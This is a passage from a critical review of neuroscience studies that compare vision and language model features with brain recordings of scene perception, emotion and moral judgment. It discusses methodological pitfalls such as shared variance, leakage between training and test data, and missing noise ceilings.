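| Human, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

Language models predicted high-level visual cortex about equally well in humans and macaques. They predicted early visual cortex poorly, which shows that the regressions could not fit just any data. Models that did better for humans also tended to do better for macaques, with a rank correlation of 0.64 among the language models.

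Vision models outperformed language models by more in macaques than in humans, so Conwell and colleagues checked whether language explained something specific to humans. They predicted the human responses from the macaque responses, the best vision model and the best language model, and split the explained variance among the three. The macaque responses shared 67 percent of it with at least one of the models. They missed the rest, with the vision model alone accounting for 18.4 percentage points and the language model alone for 14.6. If language had reshaped human vision, the language model should have had the larger share.

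The experiment shows that language models can predict responses well in a brain without language. The researchers go further and argue that an effect found in both humans and monkeys can't be due to language. That is too strong, because the same score can have different causes in two species, and language might still contribute in humans. The language models predicted slightly more of the uniquely human variance in forward and lateral regions, including the extrastriate body area. Language could explain this, but so could differences between electrodes and fMRI, or between the lives of laboratory monkeys and people.

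### What the scenes contribute

The macaque result suggests a simple explanation for how a text-only model can predict activity in visual cortex. The photograph is a common cause of the viewer's neural activity and of the caption, which determines the embedding. A neuron in a macaque's temporal cortex that fires more for faces than for landscapes will respond much more to photographs whose captions contain "man" and "smiling" than to those whose captions contain "hills" and "sky". A regression can therefore link the embedding to the neuron's firing without the monkey reading the caption or the model seeing the photograph.

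The same common cause links language to the visual world more generally. People mention kitchens, pans and cooks in the same sentences because they see them in the same places, and a language model trained on billions of such sentences learns these regularities. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* describes related evidence that artificial systems grow more alike as they learn from more naturalistic data. On this view, a good brain score shows that the model and the visual system both reflect the structure of the scenes, but not whether they process the scenes in the same way.

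The people who captioned the clips in the clip experiment had already worked out who was talking to whom and whether two people were acting together. When a language model predicts ratings of joint action from these captions, its predictions may only reflect what the captioners noticed. To show that a model can perceive the interaction itself, researchers would have to start from the clips, as they did with the vision models, which predicted these social ratings less well.

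Researchers could reduce the influence of the scenes by choosing clips that match in almost everything except the social relation. For instance, a woman could help a man up from the floor in half the clips, and the same man could help the same woman up in the same room in the other half. The captions would then contain the same words, and only the roles would differ. A caption embedding that is insensitive to word order would predict nearly the same response to both, so it could not explain any difference between them in the superior temporal sulcus.

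Models built around people and their relations might do better on such a test. Garcia and colleagues point to a network that tracks the people and objects in a clip and the relations between them over time. Earlier researchers had used it to predict human judgments of social interaction. Garcia and colleagues also point to generative models of goals. Such a model starts with a possible goal for each person, such as helping or getting in the way, predicts how someone with that goal would move, and compares the prediction with the movement in the clip. It then selects the goal that best explains the movement. Unlike a caption embedding, these models have to represent who is doing what to whom. But most of the goal models can't yet work from raw video, so someone has to supply the locations of the people and objects.

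## Predicting emotional responses from language and vision models

Someone watching a woman help a man up from the floor may notice that he looks embarrassed, feel sorry for him, and show increased activity in some brain region. Studies of emotion measure one or more of these, and a model that predicts one may not predict the others.

### Emotion shown, felt and measured

Shown emotion is the emotion a stimulus expresses, such as a man's embarrassment or the fear in a passage of a story. Researchers measure it by asking people, or increasingly a language model, to label the content. Felt emotion is what the viewer or listener experiences. Researchers measure it mainly through people's reports, which often come from people other than those in the scanner. The measured brain activity may depend on both kinds of emotion, and it certainly depends on faces, movement, sound and much else in the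 stimulus.

Shown and felt emotion often differ. Hixson describes her distress near the start of her story, and the audience laughs.

Two analyses of the same brain recordings, from 26 people who heard the first chapter of *Alice in Wonderland*, illustrate the difference between the emotions a text expresses and those it evokes. In *Decoding Naturalistic Emotion Dynamics from the Brain*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 score short passages of the text for eight emotions and trained regressions to predict these scores from the recordings. Ten students rated how well the scores matched the sentiments in a fifth of the passages, giving an average of 7.8 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues treat the scores as a stand-in for what the listeners felt, although the students judged only what the text expresses. In *Emotion Analysis in the Human Brain Evoked by Language Stimulation*, Miura and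 Kobayashi (2026) asked 80 readers to rate their own emotions after each sentence, ignoring those of the characters. When Alice sits down and cries because she can't reach the key, GPT-4 would presumably give a high score for sadness, while a reader might report amusement.

### What people's ratings predict

Human ratings of emotion provide a baseline for judging how much a model's features improve predictions of brain activity. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020), in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, scanned five people while they watched 2,181 silent clips. Other people had already reported what they felt while watching the clips, using 34 emotion categories, such as joy and horror, and 14 broader dimensions, such as valence and arousal. The researchers fitted encoding models that predicted the five participants'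 brain responses from the averages of these ratings.

The categories predicted activity better than the dimensions in 368 of 370 brain regions. Adding the dimensions to the categories raised the number of significantly predicted voxels by 1.8 percent, while adding the categories to the dimensions raised it by 76 percent. There are more categories than dimensions, which helps but probably doesn't fully explain their advantage. When the researchers used emotions decoded from brain activity to identify which clip a person had watched, they were correct 75 percent of the time with a random 14 of the categories and 69 percent with the 14 dimensions, where chance is 50 percent.

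They also compared the emotion categories with two descriptions of the clips' content. One came from a network trained to recognize objects, and the other from labels that people had assigned, such as "cats", "indoor" and "sports".

| Part of the brain | Features that tended to predict best |
|---|---|
| Visual areas and others close to the senses | Object features |
| Regions between the senses and the areas below | Content labels |
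| Inferior parietal lobule, temporal area TE, and the dorsolateral, dorsomedial, ventromedial and orbital parts of the prefrontal cortex | Emotion categories |
| Amygdala and other subcortical regions, with lower accuracy overall | Emotion categories |

Horikawa and colleagues argue that any region where emotion wins, even marginally, should count as encoding emotional experience, or at least the kind of experience a scene invites. The definitions of unique variance give this argument some support. If scores are shares of variance, then

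$$R^2_E-R^2_S=U_E-U_S$$

so when emotion features outperform content labels, their unique share must be the larger one, and it must be above zero unless the estimates are off. But it is unique only relative to these labels. A label such as "indoor" captures little of what happens in a scene, and a richer description of the events, such as a good caption embedding, might account for much of what the emotion ratings explain. The comparison is good evidence that the ratings carry information that simple labels lack, and weaker evidence that the regions respond to emotion.

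Horikawa and colleagues also point out that the regions where emotion was the best predictor overlap with the theory-of-mind network. The activity could therefore reflect how viewers thought others would feel. The researchers showed each clip only once because surprise fades with repetition, so they could not estimate a noise ceiling.

*Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* (Abdel-Ghaffar, Huth and colleagues, 2024) used ratings that were closer to the viewers' own responses. Six people looked at 1,620 images in the scanner and judged whether each was negative, neutral or positive and how arousing it was. The researchers sorted the images into 21 semantic categories, which they combined with three levels of valence and two of arousal to get 126 features. They added 18 compound features such as "rotten food", then fitted the encoding model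 on 1,440 of the images and tested it on the other 180.

The combined model predicted brain activity better than valence and arousal alone in all six people, and better than the semantic categories alone in four. The improvement over the categories appeared in and around areas that respond to faces and bodies. In every person, the improvement was also larger for pictures of people and animals than for objects and places. Removing the variance linked to the viewers' pulse and breathing had little effect on the scores.

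Many voxels in these visual areas therefore seem to track both what a picture contains and how good or bad it is. But the categories are coarse. A snarling dog and a sleeping one would presumably fall into the same category, yet they differ in posture, visible teeth and distance from the camera as well as in valence. Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues think that combining content and valence helps guide action. They summarized the voxels' preferences in 20 components, which explained 40 percent of the variance in how other people matched images to responses such as "retreat from".

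### Vision models trained with and without emotion

Ratings take a lot of human labor, and they do not show how a visual system could get from an image to a feeling. Kragel, Reddan, LaBar and Wager addressed both problems in 2019 with EmoNet, which they made by retraining AlexNet, an object-recognition network, to sort scenes into 20 emotion categories from the image alone. Horikawa and colleagues list this work among studies that had not adequately separated emotion from sensory and semantic features, and in their own data emotion had an advantage over those features mainly outside the visual cortex.

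Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, used EmoNet to predict activity in the amygdala, which receives much of its sensory input from the ventral visual stream. They used recordings of 20 people who had watched the film *500 Days of Summer*. They ran every fifth frame through EmoNet and fitted a regression that compressed the 4,096 activations of its second-to-last layer to 20 dimensions. The model received no dialogue or music, although the viewers heard both.

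The average correlation was about 0.05 in the amygdala, 0.07 in the inferotemporal cortex and 0.22 in early visual cortex. The amygdala's correlation is reliably above zero across 20 people but explains only about 0.2 percent of the variance. The amygdala is small and deep, so its noise ceiling is probably low too. Jang and Kragel chose this layer because it best approximates late stages of visual processing, but it fit early visual cortex best. They also divided each viewer's data at random for cross-validation. If this put neighboring images of the same scene into both training and test data, slow drifts in the signal would have leaked from one to the other, as they did in the passage experiments, and even the amygdala's small correlation would be somewhat too high.

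Jang and Kragel then ran two standard collections of emotional photographs through the fitted models. The activity the models predicted for a photograph was related to the valence people had reported for it, in an analysis that adjusted for color and fine or coarse visual detail. The film viewers were not scanned while looking at the photographs, so this result connects reported emotion with predicted brain activity, not measured activity. Even a strong link to valence would not mean that amygdala activity measures fear, because the amygdala also responds to reward and novelty.

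A good score for EmoNet doesn't by itself show that training on emotion matters. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham et al., 2025) tested networks that had learned only to perceive images and had no emotion labels, bodily states or deliberate thought. The networks' features still explained more than half of the variance in people's ratings of how images made them feel, including valence and arousal. Conwell and colleagues take this as evidence that perception itself accounts for much of the emotional response that psychologists usually attribute to the body or to conscious thought. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* similarly describes selectivity for emotion in networks trained only to recognize objects.

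Their result could also be obtained with a network that has no likes or dislikes. Most people like puppies and dislike wounds, so a network that distinguishes the two supplies nearly everything a regression needs to predict which pictures people find pleasant. The regression learns these preferences from human ratings.

Language models can produce such ratings directly, without a regression. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, gave several models the same rating tasks that people had done for published sets of words and pictures. For one set of pictures, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. The sets and their ratings have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. In every comparison, ratings varied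 less across twenty runs of the same model than across people. We can therefore use these models to estimate how a picture usually affects people, but we learn much less about how it affected the person in the scanner.

### A model that beat human ratings

In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the brain recordings of Horikawa and colleagues to compare representations of emotion from two AI models with human ratings. A vision-language model predicted brain activity better than the ratings did. Du, Lu and colleagues argue that ratings predict brain activity poorly because they force feelings onto fixed scales, and that a simpler task would capture the structure of emotion better.

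The task shows three clips and asks which one differs from the other two in the emotion it evokes. Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters that can process video, made 7.1 million such choices over 2,180 clips. Llama 3.1, a text-only model with 70 billion parameters, made 5.5 million based on written captions. Du and colleagues then gave each clip a list of 30 non-negative numbers, **x**, chosen so that they reproduce the choices. The probability that clips *i* and *j* are the similar pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

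$$P(i,j\mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Two clips therefore get similar lists of numbers if the model often groups them together and leaves out a third clip. A penalty keeps most of the numbers close to zero, which makes the 30 components easier to interpret. Many components match a human emotion category, and some mix a category with a dimension, such as horror with a sense that things are getting worse.

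The researchers compared these lists with brain activity using encoding models and representational similarity analysis in small spheres of tissue. The vision-language model's lists matched the brain better than lists from human ratings, even when the human lists combined categories and dimensions. In some voxels, the model's score reached 160 percent of the score from human ratings. The advantage appeared in all five viewers and was clearest in regions such as the temporo-parietal junction, the inferior parietal lobule, high-level visual cortex and the medial superior temporal area, which responds to motion. The vision-language model also beat the text-only model.

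No person did the odd-one-out task, however. Du and colleagues simulated the human choices from the existing ratings, by treating the two clips with the most similar ratings as the pair. The simulated choices therefore contain no information that was missing from the ratings, and the human lists matched the brain about as well as the raw ratings did. Because the experiment compares a model's judgments with human ratings, we can't tell whether the model did better because of the task or because of the information it has about the clips. Du and colleagues acknowledge that collecting real judgments from people would be a valuable next step. I think their main hypothesis is untested until someone does this.

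Du and colleagues selected clips for the similarity analysis by how well an encoding model trained on all the other clips predicted the responses to each one, keeping those it predicted best. The paper gives the number of clips as 100 in one sentence and 1,000 in another. If the encoding model's features came from one of the representations under comparison, this selection would favor that representation. In the encoding analysis, which does not depend on the selection, they describe only "consistent trends" in favor of the vision-language model.

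Even if the advantage is real, it does not show that the model captures people's feelings better than people do. The model was compared with average ratings from 9 to 17 strangers, not with the viewers' own reports. Brain activity is also the wrong standard for judging a report of feeling, because it reflects much besides feeling. Suppose visible bodies account for 9 percent of a voxel's variance and the viewer's sympathy for 1 percent. A perfect report of sympathy would explain 1 percent. An embedding that contained nothing about sympathy but captured half of the information about bodies would explain 4.5 percent, and would seem to represent the emotion far better.

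Several details suggest that something like this happened. The vision-language model was prompted to describe the content of each clip as well as the emotional response, which encourages choices based on content. Part of its advantage was in areas that process motion and complex visual form. The text-only model's lists predicted the emotion category that people reported slightly better than the vision-language model's lists did, at 72 percent against 70 percent when three guesses were allowed. The extra information that helps the vision-language model predict brain activity is therefore probably about something other than reported emotion. This explanation is less obvious for the temporo-parietal junction, although activity there may reflect what the people in a clip are doing.

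Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to *sensory grounding*, the idea that a system needs contact with the visible world to form brain-like concepts of emotion. But the models also differed in size, developer and training, and the text-only model received one short caption while the other received video frames. A cleaner test would give both models only the captions. If the vision-language model still did better, its visual training would be a better explanation than the richer input.

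They propose a further experiment, using a system that edits a clip by changing one of the 30 components. Viewers would see pairs of clips that differ in one component, such as fear, while researchers measured the difference in their brain activity. The results would be hard to interpret, as one of their examples shows. When they raised the fear component in a clip of a peaceful campfire, the edited clip showed a vehicle jumping through flames. Any brain region that responds to vehicles, fire or sudden movement would also respond to the difference.

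### Emotion features in stories

For stories, researchers have a transcript, so they can take features of emotion and of general meaning from the same language model. This makes the baseline stronger, but the two sets of features are heavily correlated.

Miura and Kobayashi used the *Alice* recordings and recordings of 49 people listening to an English audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They trained the language model BERT to recognize emotions, first on about 58,000 online comments and then on their readers' ratings of 62 sentences from *Alice*. For each sentence, the resulting classifier produced 80 emotion scores, and the original BERT produced an embedding to represent general meaning. They then used ridge regression to predict each voxel's activity from the emotion scores and the embeddings together.

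To isolate emotion, they set the 80 scores to zero, predicted the activity again, and subtracted this from the full prediction. In a linear model, the subtraction has a simple result:

$$(\beta_L\cdot x_L+\beta_E\cdot x_E)-\beta_L\cdot x_L=\beta_E\cdot x_E$$

Here *L* stands for the language features and *E* for the emotion scores. The remainder is the part of the prediction that the regression assigned to the emotion scores. When the two sets overlap, ridge regression divides the shared part between them, so the remainder will differ from zero almost everywhere, even if the emotion scores don't improve the prediction at all. The maps of "emotion-only" activity, with strong values in the orbitofrontal and lateral occipital cortex, therefore do not show that emotion adds anything to general meaning in those regions. Variance partitioning would have measured the improvement directly on held-out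 data.

The scores are tiny, with an average correlation over all voxels of about 0.013 for *Alice* and 0.012 for *The Little Prince*. Among the voxels that passed a significance test, the average rose to 0.092 and 0.055, but the paper reports that 98.6 and 96.6 percent of voxels passed. These figures can't all come from the same set of voxels. If 98.6 percent of the voxels averaged 0.092, the rest would need an average correlation of about −5 to bring the overall average down to 0.013, and a correlation can't go below −1. Miura and Kobayashi describe the regions they found as emotion-related rather than specific to emotion, and the method couldn't support a stronger claim even with larger scores.

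In the conference abstract *LLM-derived emotion vectors predict MEG responses beyond acoustics and word embeddings*, Ma and Li (2026) tried to remove the competing information beforehand. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the magnetic fields of neural activity at millisecond resolution, to record 32 Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. They derived emotion features with a technique that Sofroniew and colleagues had applied to a model's internal activations earlier in 2026. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote stories on 100 topics for each of 12 emotions, such as afraid, proud and guilty. Ma and Li averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, which gave 12 directions in the model's activation space. They then scored each word of the audiobook on how closely its activations point in each direction.

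These scores represent shown emotion, or more exactly the emotion that the model's activations associate with the text. Ma and Li removed from the MEG responses whatever sound features and the model's word embeddings could predict, and found that the listeners' remaining responses still resembled one another, mostly in the temporal lobes. When tested on the last of the book's nine sections, the 12 scores predicted responses in the superior temporal gyrus on both sides of the brain. On the right, the pattern resembled what remained after the removal, while on the left it looked more like the maps for sound and word embeddings.

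The right-hemisphere result is more interesting, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the regression on the emotion scores predicted the remaining responses or the original ones. If it predicted the original ones, the scores could succeed by carrying general meaning. It is equally important which word embeddings were used. Apart from a division by length, each emotion score is a weighted sum of a word's activations at layer 15 of the model, so a regression on all the activations at that layer could reproduce nearly everything the 12 scores predict. If Ma and Li had removed those activations completely, the scores should have had almost nothing left to explain. Their success would then mean that the embeddings came from a different layer with less context, or that the removal was incomplete. Even so, testing on a separate section of the book and removing sound first make this a better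 design than a simple fit with emotion labels.

Neither experiment measured what the scanned listeners felt. Sadhukha, Jolly and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Mapping idiographic affective interpretations to brain activity using semantic embeddings*. They scanned 122 people watching eight films in which someone tells a story from their life. Afterward the participants read the transcripts, marked the moments that had affected them most, and described what they had thought and felt at those moments. The researchers turned these comments into embeddings, filled in the moments without comments using data from participants with similar responses, and compared changes in the embeddings over time with changes in brain activity.

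They found preliminary links in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and in areas toward the back of the brain. This is the only one of these studies in which a language model's features describe what the people in the scanner felt, because the model received the viewers' own words about their reactions. The comments presumably also mention what happened in the films, so the features may again predict brain activity through content rather than emotion. Comparing two viewers at the same moment of the same film would help, because the content is then identical. If one viewer reports pity and the other irritation, a difference in their brain activity that the comments predict is much more likely to reflect how they felt.

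### Brain maps without brain recordings

*Decoding Neural Emotion Patterns through Large Language Model Embeddings* presents maps of emotion in the brain made without brain recordings. It analyzes only text, including online comments, conversations with chatbots and transcripts of clinical interviews. It describes its method as a cheap alternative to brain imaging, and reports that the words of depressed people reveal reduced engagement of the left insula.

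The method turns each piece of text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, reduces the embeddings to the three components that retain the most variation, and sorts the texts into 29 clusters. The three components give each cluster a position in three-dimensional space. The method compares these positions with the coordinates of 29 brain regions in a standard brain atlas and assigns each cluster to the nearest region that has not already been assigned.

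The three axes of the text space are unrelated to the three axes of the brain. One component might separate formal from casual writing, for example, which does not correspond to left and right or front and back in the brain. The direction of each component is also arbitrary, because the compression works equally well if an axis is reversed. Reversing the axis that stands for left and right would send clusters from the left side of the brain toward the right, so the finding about the left insula could become one about the right insula with no change in the texts. The matching also assigns a cluster to every region, including the amygdala, whatever the texts are about, so even a collection of weather reports would produce a complete map.

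Depressed and healthy speakers may really talk differently, and the embeddings may well detect this. The names of the brain regions add nothing to that finding. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the work, which did not measure brain activity, as a successful mapping of emotional text to brain structures, alongside research that did.

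## Comparing brain patterns for moral scenarios with language models

When people judge an act morally, they usually consider who did it, what that person knew and who got hurt. Neuroscientists have studied such judgments for more than two decades, mostly by having people read short scenarios in a brain scanner. Few of these studies have used language models. Karpov and colleagues described their 2024 experiment, which used small models, as the first to compare a language model with brain activity during moral reasoning. The earlier brain studies are essential for interpreting it because they show which moral distinctions the recordings contain.

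### Intended and accidental harm

Most people judge a harmful act more severely if the person meant it. Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, looked for a difference between intended and accidental harm in the theory-of-mind network. In their first experiment, 23 adults read 60 short stories addressed to "you". Each gave the background, the action, the outcome and then what "you" had known. In one story, you add peanuts to a dish and your cousin turns out to be allergic to them. Some people then read that you didn't know about the allergy, and others that you did. Twelve stories described intended harm, 12 accidental harm and 12 neutral acts such as eating lunch. The other 24 described disgusting but harmless acts, and the researchers left them out of this analysis. After each story, the readers rated how much blame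 "you" deserved.

The researchers used the belief and photograph stories to locate four theory-of-mind regions in each person. They split the scanning runs into odd and even halves, and in each half computed a region's average pattern of voxel responses to each kind of story. If a region distinguishes intended from accidental harm, its pattern for intended harm in the odd runs should resemble its pattern for intended harm in the even runs more than its pattern for accidental harm. A region can pass this test even if both kinds of story raise its overall activity equally.

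Only in the right temporo-parietal junction did patterns differ reliably between intended and accidental harm. The result held in two further experiments, with 16 and 14 students, that used different stories and tasks. In the second of these, the students answered factual questions and made no moral judgments. Across all 53 people, patterns correlated at about 0.74 for the same kind of harm and about 0.67 for different kinds, after converting the reported averages back to ordinary correlations. This gap is small but reliable. Among the 29 people with usable ratings, those whose patterns differed more between the two kinds of harm also distinguished them more in their moral judgments (*r* = 0.6). In a fourth experiment, the patterns of 16 adults with autism did not differ between intended and accidental harm in any region, although they did differ between harmful and neutral acts.

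The first experiment expressed intention by describing the same fact as known or unknown, while the other two used the same verbs with different content, such as believing that some ground beef is safe or that it is rotten. A particular verb is therefore unlikely to explain all three results. But within each experiment, the stories about intended and accidental harm differed in wording, and a language model could detect those differences without representing anyone's intention.

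The patterns did not separate true from false beliefs, or neutral acts from failed attempts to cause harm. Koster-Hale and colleagues conclude that the region's activity reflects one input to moral judgment, not the judgment itself. Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues (2015), in *When minds matter for moral judgment*, found that neural patterns carry information about intention for harmful acts but not for impure ones, such as incest. This fits evidence that people give intention less weight when judging impurity.

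### Which violations look alike in the brain

Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017), in *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*, used representational similarity analysis to find out which kinds of wrongdoing produce similar brain activity. Their 39 participants read 12 neutral scenarios and 48 moral violations. Half of the violations were physical harms, such as poisoning, or psychological harms, such as insults. The other half were purity violations, either incest or contact with something contaminating, such as drinking human blood. The researchers moved a searchlight, a small group of neighboring voxels, through the cortex. At each position, they correlated the response patterns for all 1,770 pairs of scenarios and tested whether the patterns were especially similar for pairs of a given type.

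Different harms evoked similar brain patterns in the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction on both sides, and patterns for physical harms also resembled those for psychological harms in these regions. Patterns for purity violations resembled one another in a wider set of regions, most strongly in the left inferior frontal gyrus. Harms and purity violations also evoked similar patterns to each other in regions much like the theory-of-mind network. Wasserman and colleagues suggest that moral violations of all kinds may evoke similar patterns there because they prompt similar thoughts about the people involved.

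The categories also differ in subject matter. The incest scenarios all involve sexual contact between relatives, and both partners take part. In the contamination scenarios, one person is both agent and victim, while the harm scenarios have an agent and a separate victim. A region that responds to the meaning of sentences would probably produce similar patterns for a dozen stories about siblings having sex, even if it did not respond to right and wrong. This is a serious explanation for the purity result because the left inferior frontal gyrus includes Broca's area, which is involved in language. Ratings of how disgusting the acts were improved the account of similarity in that region more than randomly shuffled ratings did, but the improvement was small.

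Wasserman and colleagues found no similarity based on intention alone, although their data include recordings that Koster-Hale and colleagues had used. Noise is probably part of the reason. Koster-Hale and colleagues averaged the patterns from about six stories of the same kind before comparing them, while Wasserman and colleagues compared patterns from single stories that each person had read once. Their analysis also included purity violations, for which intention seems to matter less. Brown, Dungan and colleagues made the shared recordings public in *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations*. Because these papers share some recordings, they do not independently confirm one another.

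In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) tested moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the scanner, 64 people judged short descriptions of acts that violated one of these foundations or merely broke a social convention. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* gives the examples of cheating on a test (a moral violation) and drinking coffee with a spoon (a breach of convention). Moral violations produced more activity than breaches of convention in regions associated with theory of mind. A classifier could also use finer patterns across the cortex to identify which foundation the act being judged violated.

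The classifier has the same weakness as the similarity maps. Stories about cheating and stories about betrayal differ in setting and vocabulary as well as in the moral foundation they violate, so successful classification does not show that the brain sorts them by foundation.

People's political orientation also affected their responses. Hopp (2021), in *Moral Idiosynchrony*, similarly found that differences in moral disposition affect how closely two people's brain responses to moral vignettes and films match. Comparing a model with an average human response therefore needs care, because an average over people who disagree may describe none of them well.

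### Training small models on moral answers and brain data

Karpov and colleagues used the public recordings of people reading about harm and purity violations. They tested RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-v2-xlarge and two sizes of BERT, with 108 million to 864 million parameters. All four models learned language mainly by filling in hidden words, and they are not designed to write long replies as chatbots are. The researchers chose them partly to save computing power and partly because such models had done well on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions.

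They trained some models further to answer the ETHICS questions about everyday common sense, in which the model decides whether an act is wrong. They trained others to predict brain activity from the text of a scenario, and others to do both, either together or one after the other. For the brain activity, they used a version of the recordings that summarizes each brain image as 1,024 numbers, one for each region of a brain atlas. In all, they carried out 450 training runs.

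The researchers report brain scores for three of the four models. The table gives each score as an average over the model's layers.

| Further training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-v2-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.271 |
| ETHICS only | – | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| ETHICS and fMRI together | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.273 |
| ETHICS, then fMRI | – | 0.144 | 0.264 |
| fMRI, then ETHICS | – | – | 0.237 |

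No kind of training raised a model's score significantly. The only increase was 0.002, for DeBERTa after training on the ETHICS questions and brain data together, and the standard deviation of the scores was 0.096. Training on brain data did not reliably improve the answers to the ETHICS questions either.

Karpov and colleagues also compared brain scores in regions associated with language, morality, theory of mind and vision. They used the visual regions as a control because they did not expect moral training to improve the fit there. The models did no better in the other regions than in the control regions, and the researchers conclude that the experiment did not have the effect they wanted.

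### How much the null result shows

A modest amount of training on these brain recordings did not make three fairly small models more similar to the recordings. The experiment also gives some evidence that learning to answer moral questions does not raise a model's brain score. RoBERTa had the highest average accuracy on the standard ETHICS test, at 79 percent over 18 runs of training on ETHICS alone, but its brain score was lower after that training than before.

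That evidence is weak because the training was unstable. DeBERTa's accuracy averaged 64 percent over three runs on ETHICS alone, where guessing would give about 50 percent, although its best run reached 92 percent. In some runs the model evidently learned little about the moral questions, so we can't use the brain scores from those runs to judge the effect of learning to answer them.

The recordings may also have lost the most important information, the fine pattern that distinguishes intended from accidental harm. Koster-Hale and colleagues found this difference in the pattern across voxels in a sphere with a radius of 9 millimeters, which contains about 85 voxels at their scanning resolution. An atlas with 1,024 regions for the whole brain probably reduces an area of this size to a few numbers, so the fine pattern largely disappears. A model that represented intention perfectly could then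 fail to improve its brain score because the summarized recordings no longer distinguish the two kinds of harm.

The spread of 0.096 does not rule out a small real gain. If most of the spread comes from differences between people, because some recordings are noisier than others, the score could still rise by 0.01 in nearly everyone. Detecting this would require comparing each person's scores before and after training. But the averages in the table mostly fell, so it would be hard to argue that there was a hidden gain.

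The comparison with visual regions makes the original scores, including DeBERTa's 0.271, harder to interpret. Participants read the scenarios on a screen, so their visual cortex would respond to the amount of text, which a language model's activations also encode. A model could therefore fit visual regions quite well without any relevant moral information, which makes these regions a poor control for testing whether moral training worked. A similar score in the regions associated with morality is also no evidence that the model shares moral content with the brain, since text length might explain both scores.

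Karpov and colleagues do not report a noise ceiling or a baseline of simple features such as text length. They also don't specify whether the held-out brain activity came from new scenarios or from other people reading the same ones. If it came from other people, a regression could succeed by learning which response goes with which scenario, even if each scenario were represented by a fixed list of random numbers. Having so few scenarios would make this considerably easier. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether language models and brains represent moral cases alike. Karpov and colleagues call for more data on moral reasoning.

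### Studies since 2024

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that compares a larger language model with brain recordings of people judging moral scenarios. Recent work on the similarity of models and brains mostly uses recordings of people following stories. For example, Sourati and colleagues used the Moth stories, *The Little Prince* and the short passages. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) used recordings of people reading a book chapter and Moth stories, and its largest model is a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. Some of these stories raise moral questions, but the researchers did not vary the moral content while keeping the rest the same.

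The closest recent study, *MoralNet* (Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues, 2025), is a preliminary conference abstract that uses an image model. The researchers retrained AlexNet to sort photographs into ten moral categories, including care, harm and betrayal. The network classified 27.4 percent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 23.6 percent for a classifier that used only the objects AlexNet had detected, so most of its success may come from recognizing objects.

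Lauer and colleagues then scanned 30 people as they viewed 120 of the photographs. They predicted the network's final-layer activations from activity in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. The average correlation was 0.19, or about 81 percent of the noise ceiling. They held out people for this test but not photographs, so the regression was trained on other viewers' responses to every test photograph. It could have succeeded by identifying the photograph from the brain pattern, whether or not the network's activations described anything moral.

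### A similarity matrix for four scenarios

A small example shows how a language model could match the brain's responses to moral scenarios without representing intention. Experiments on moral judgment often cross intention with outcome, and *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* names the four resulting cases successful harm, accidental harm, attempted harm and no harm. The peanut story can supply all four:

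1. *Successful harm:* You think your cousin is allergic to peanuts. You put some in his dinner, and he ends up in the hospital.
2. *Accidental harm:* You think your cousin can eat peanuts. You put some in his dinner, and he ends up in the hospital.
3. *Attempted harm:* You think your cousin is allergic to peanuts. You put some in his dinner, and he enjoys the meal.
4. *No harm:* You think your cousin can eat peanuts. You put some in his dinner, and he enjoys the meal.

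Four scenarios make six pairs. For each pair, the table shows an invented similarity for a brain region that responds strongly to the outcome and weakly to the intention. It also shows the similarity from a model whose embedding records only whether the text is about a hospital visit or a pleasant meal.

| Pair | Same outcome | Same intention | Brain | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.9 |
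| 3 and 4 | Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 4 | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | No | No | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | No | No | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two columns of similarities correlate at 0.97, even though the model treats attempted harm and an innocent dinner as the same kind of event. A researcher who reported only the correlation might miss this and conclude that the model organizes moral cases as the brain does.

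The last four pairs provide a test for intention. Each combines a hospital story with a pleasant meal, so the difference in outcome affects them all equally. If *s*<sub>13</sub> is the similarity between scenarios 1 and 3, and so on, the effect of intention is

$$T=\frac{s_{13}+s_{24}}{2}-\frac{s_{14}+s_{23}}{2}$$

*T* is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for the brain region and zero for the model. In representational similarity analysis, a match between the two is evidence about intention only if the model reproduces both this difference and the large one between hospital and dinner.

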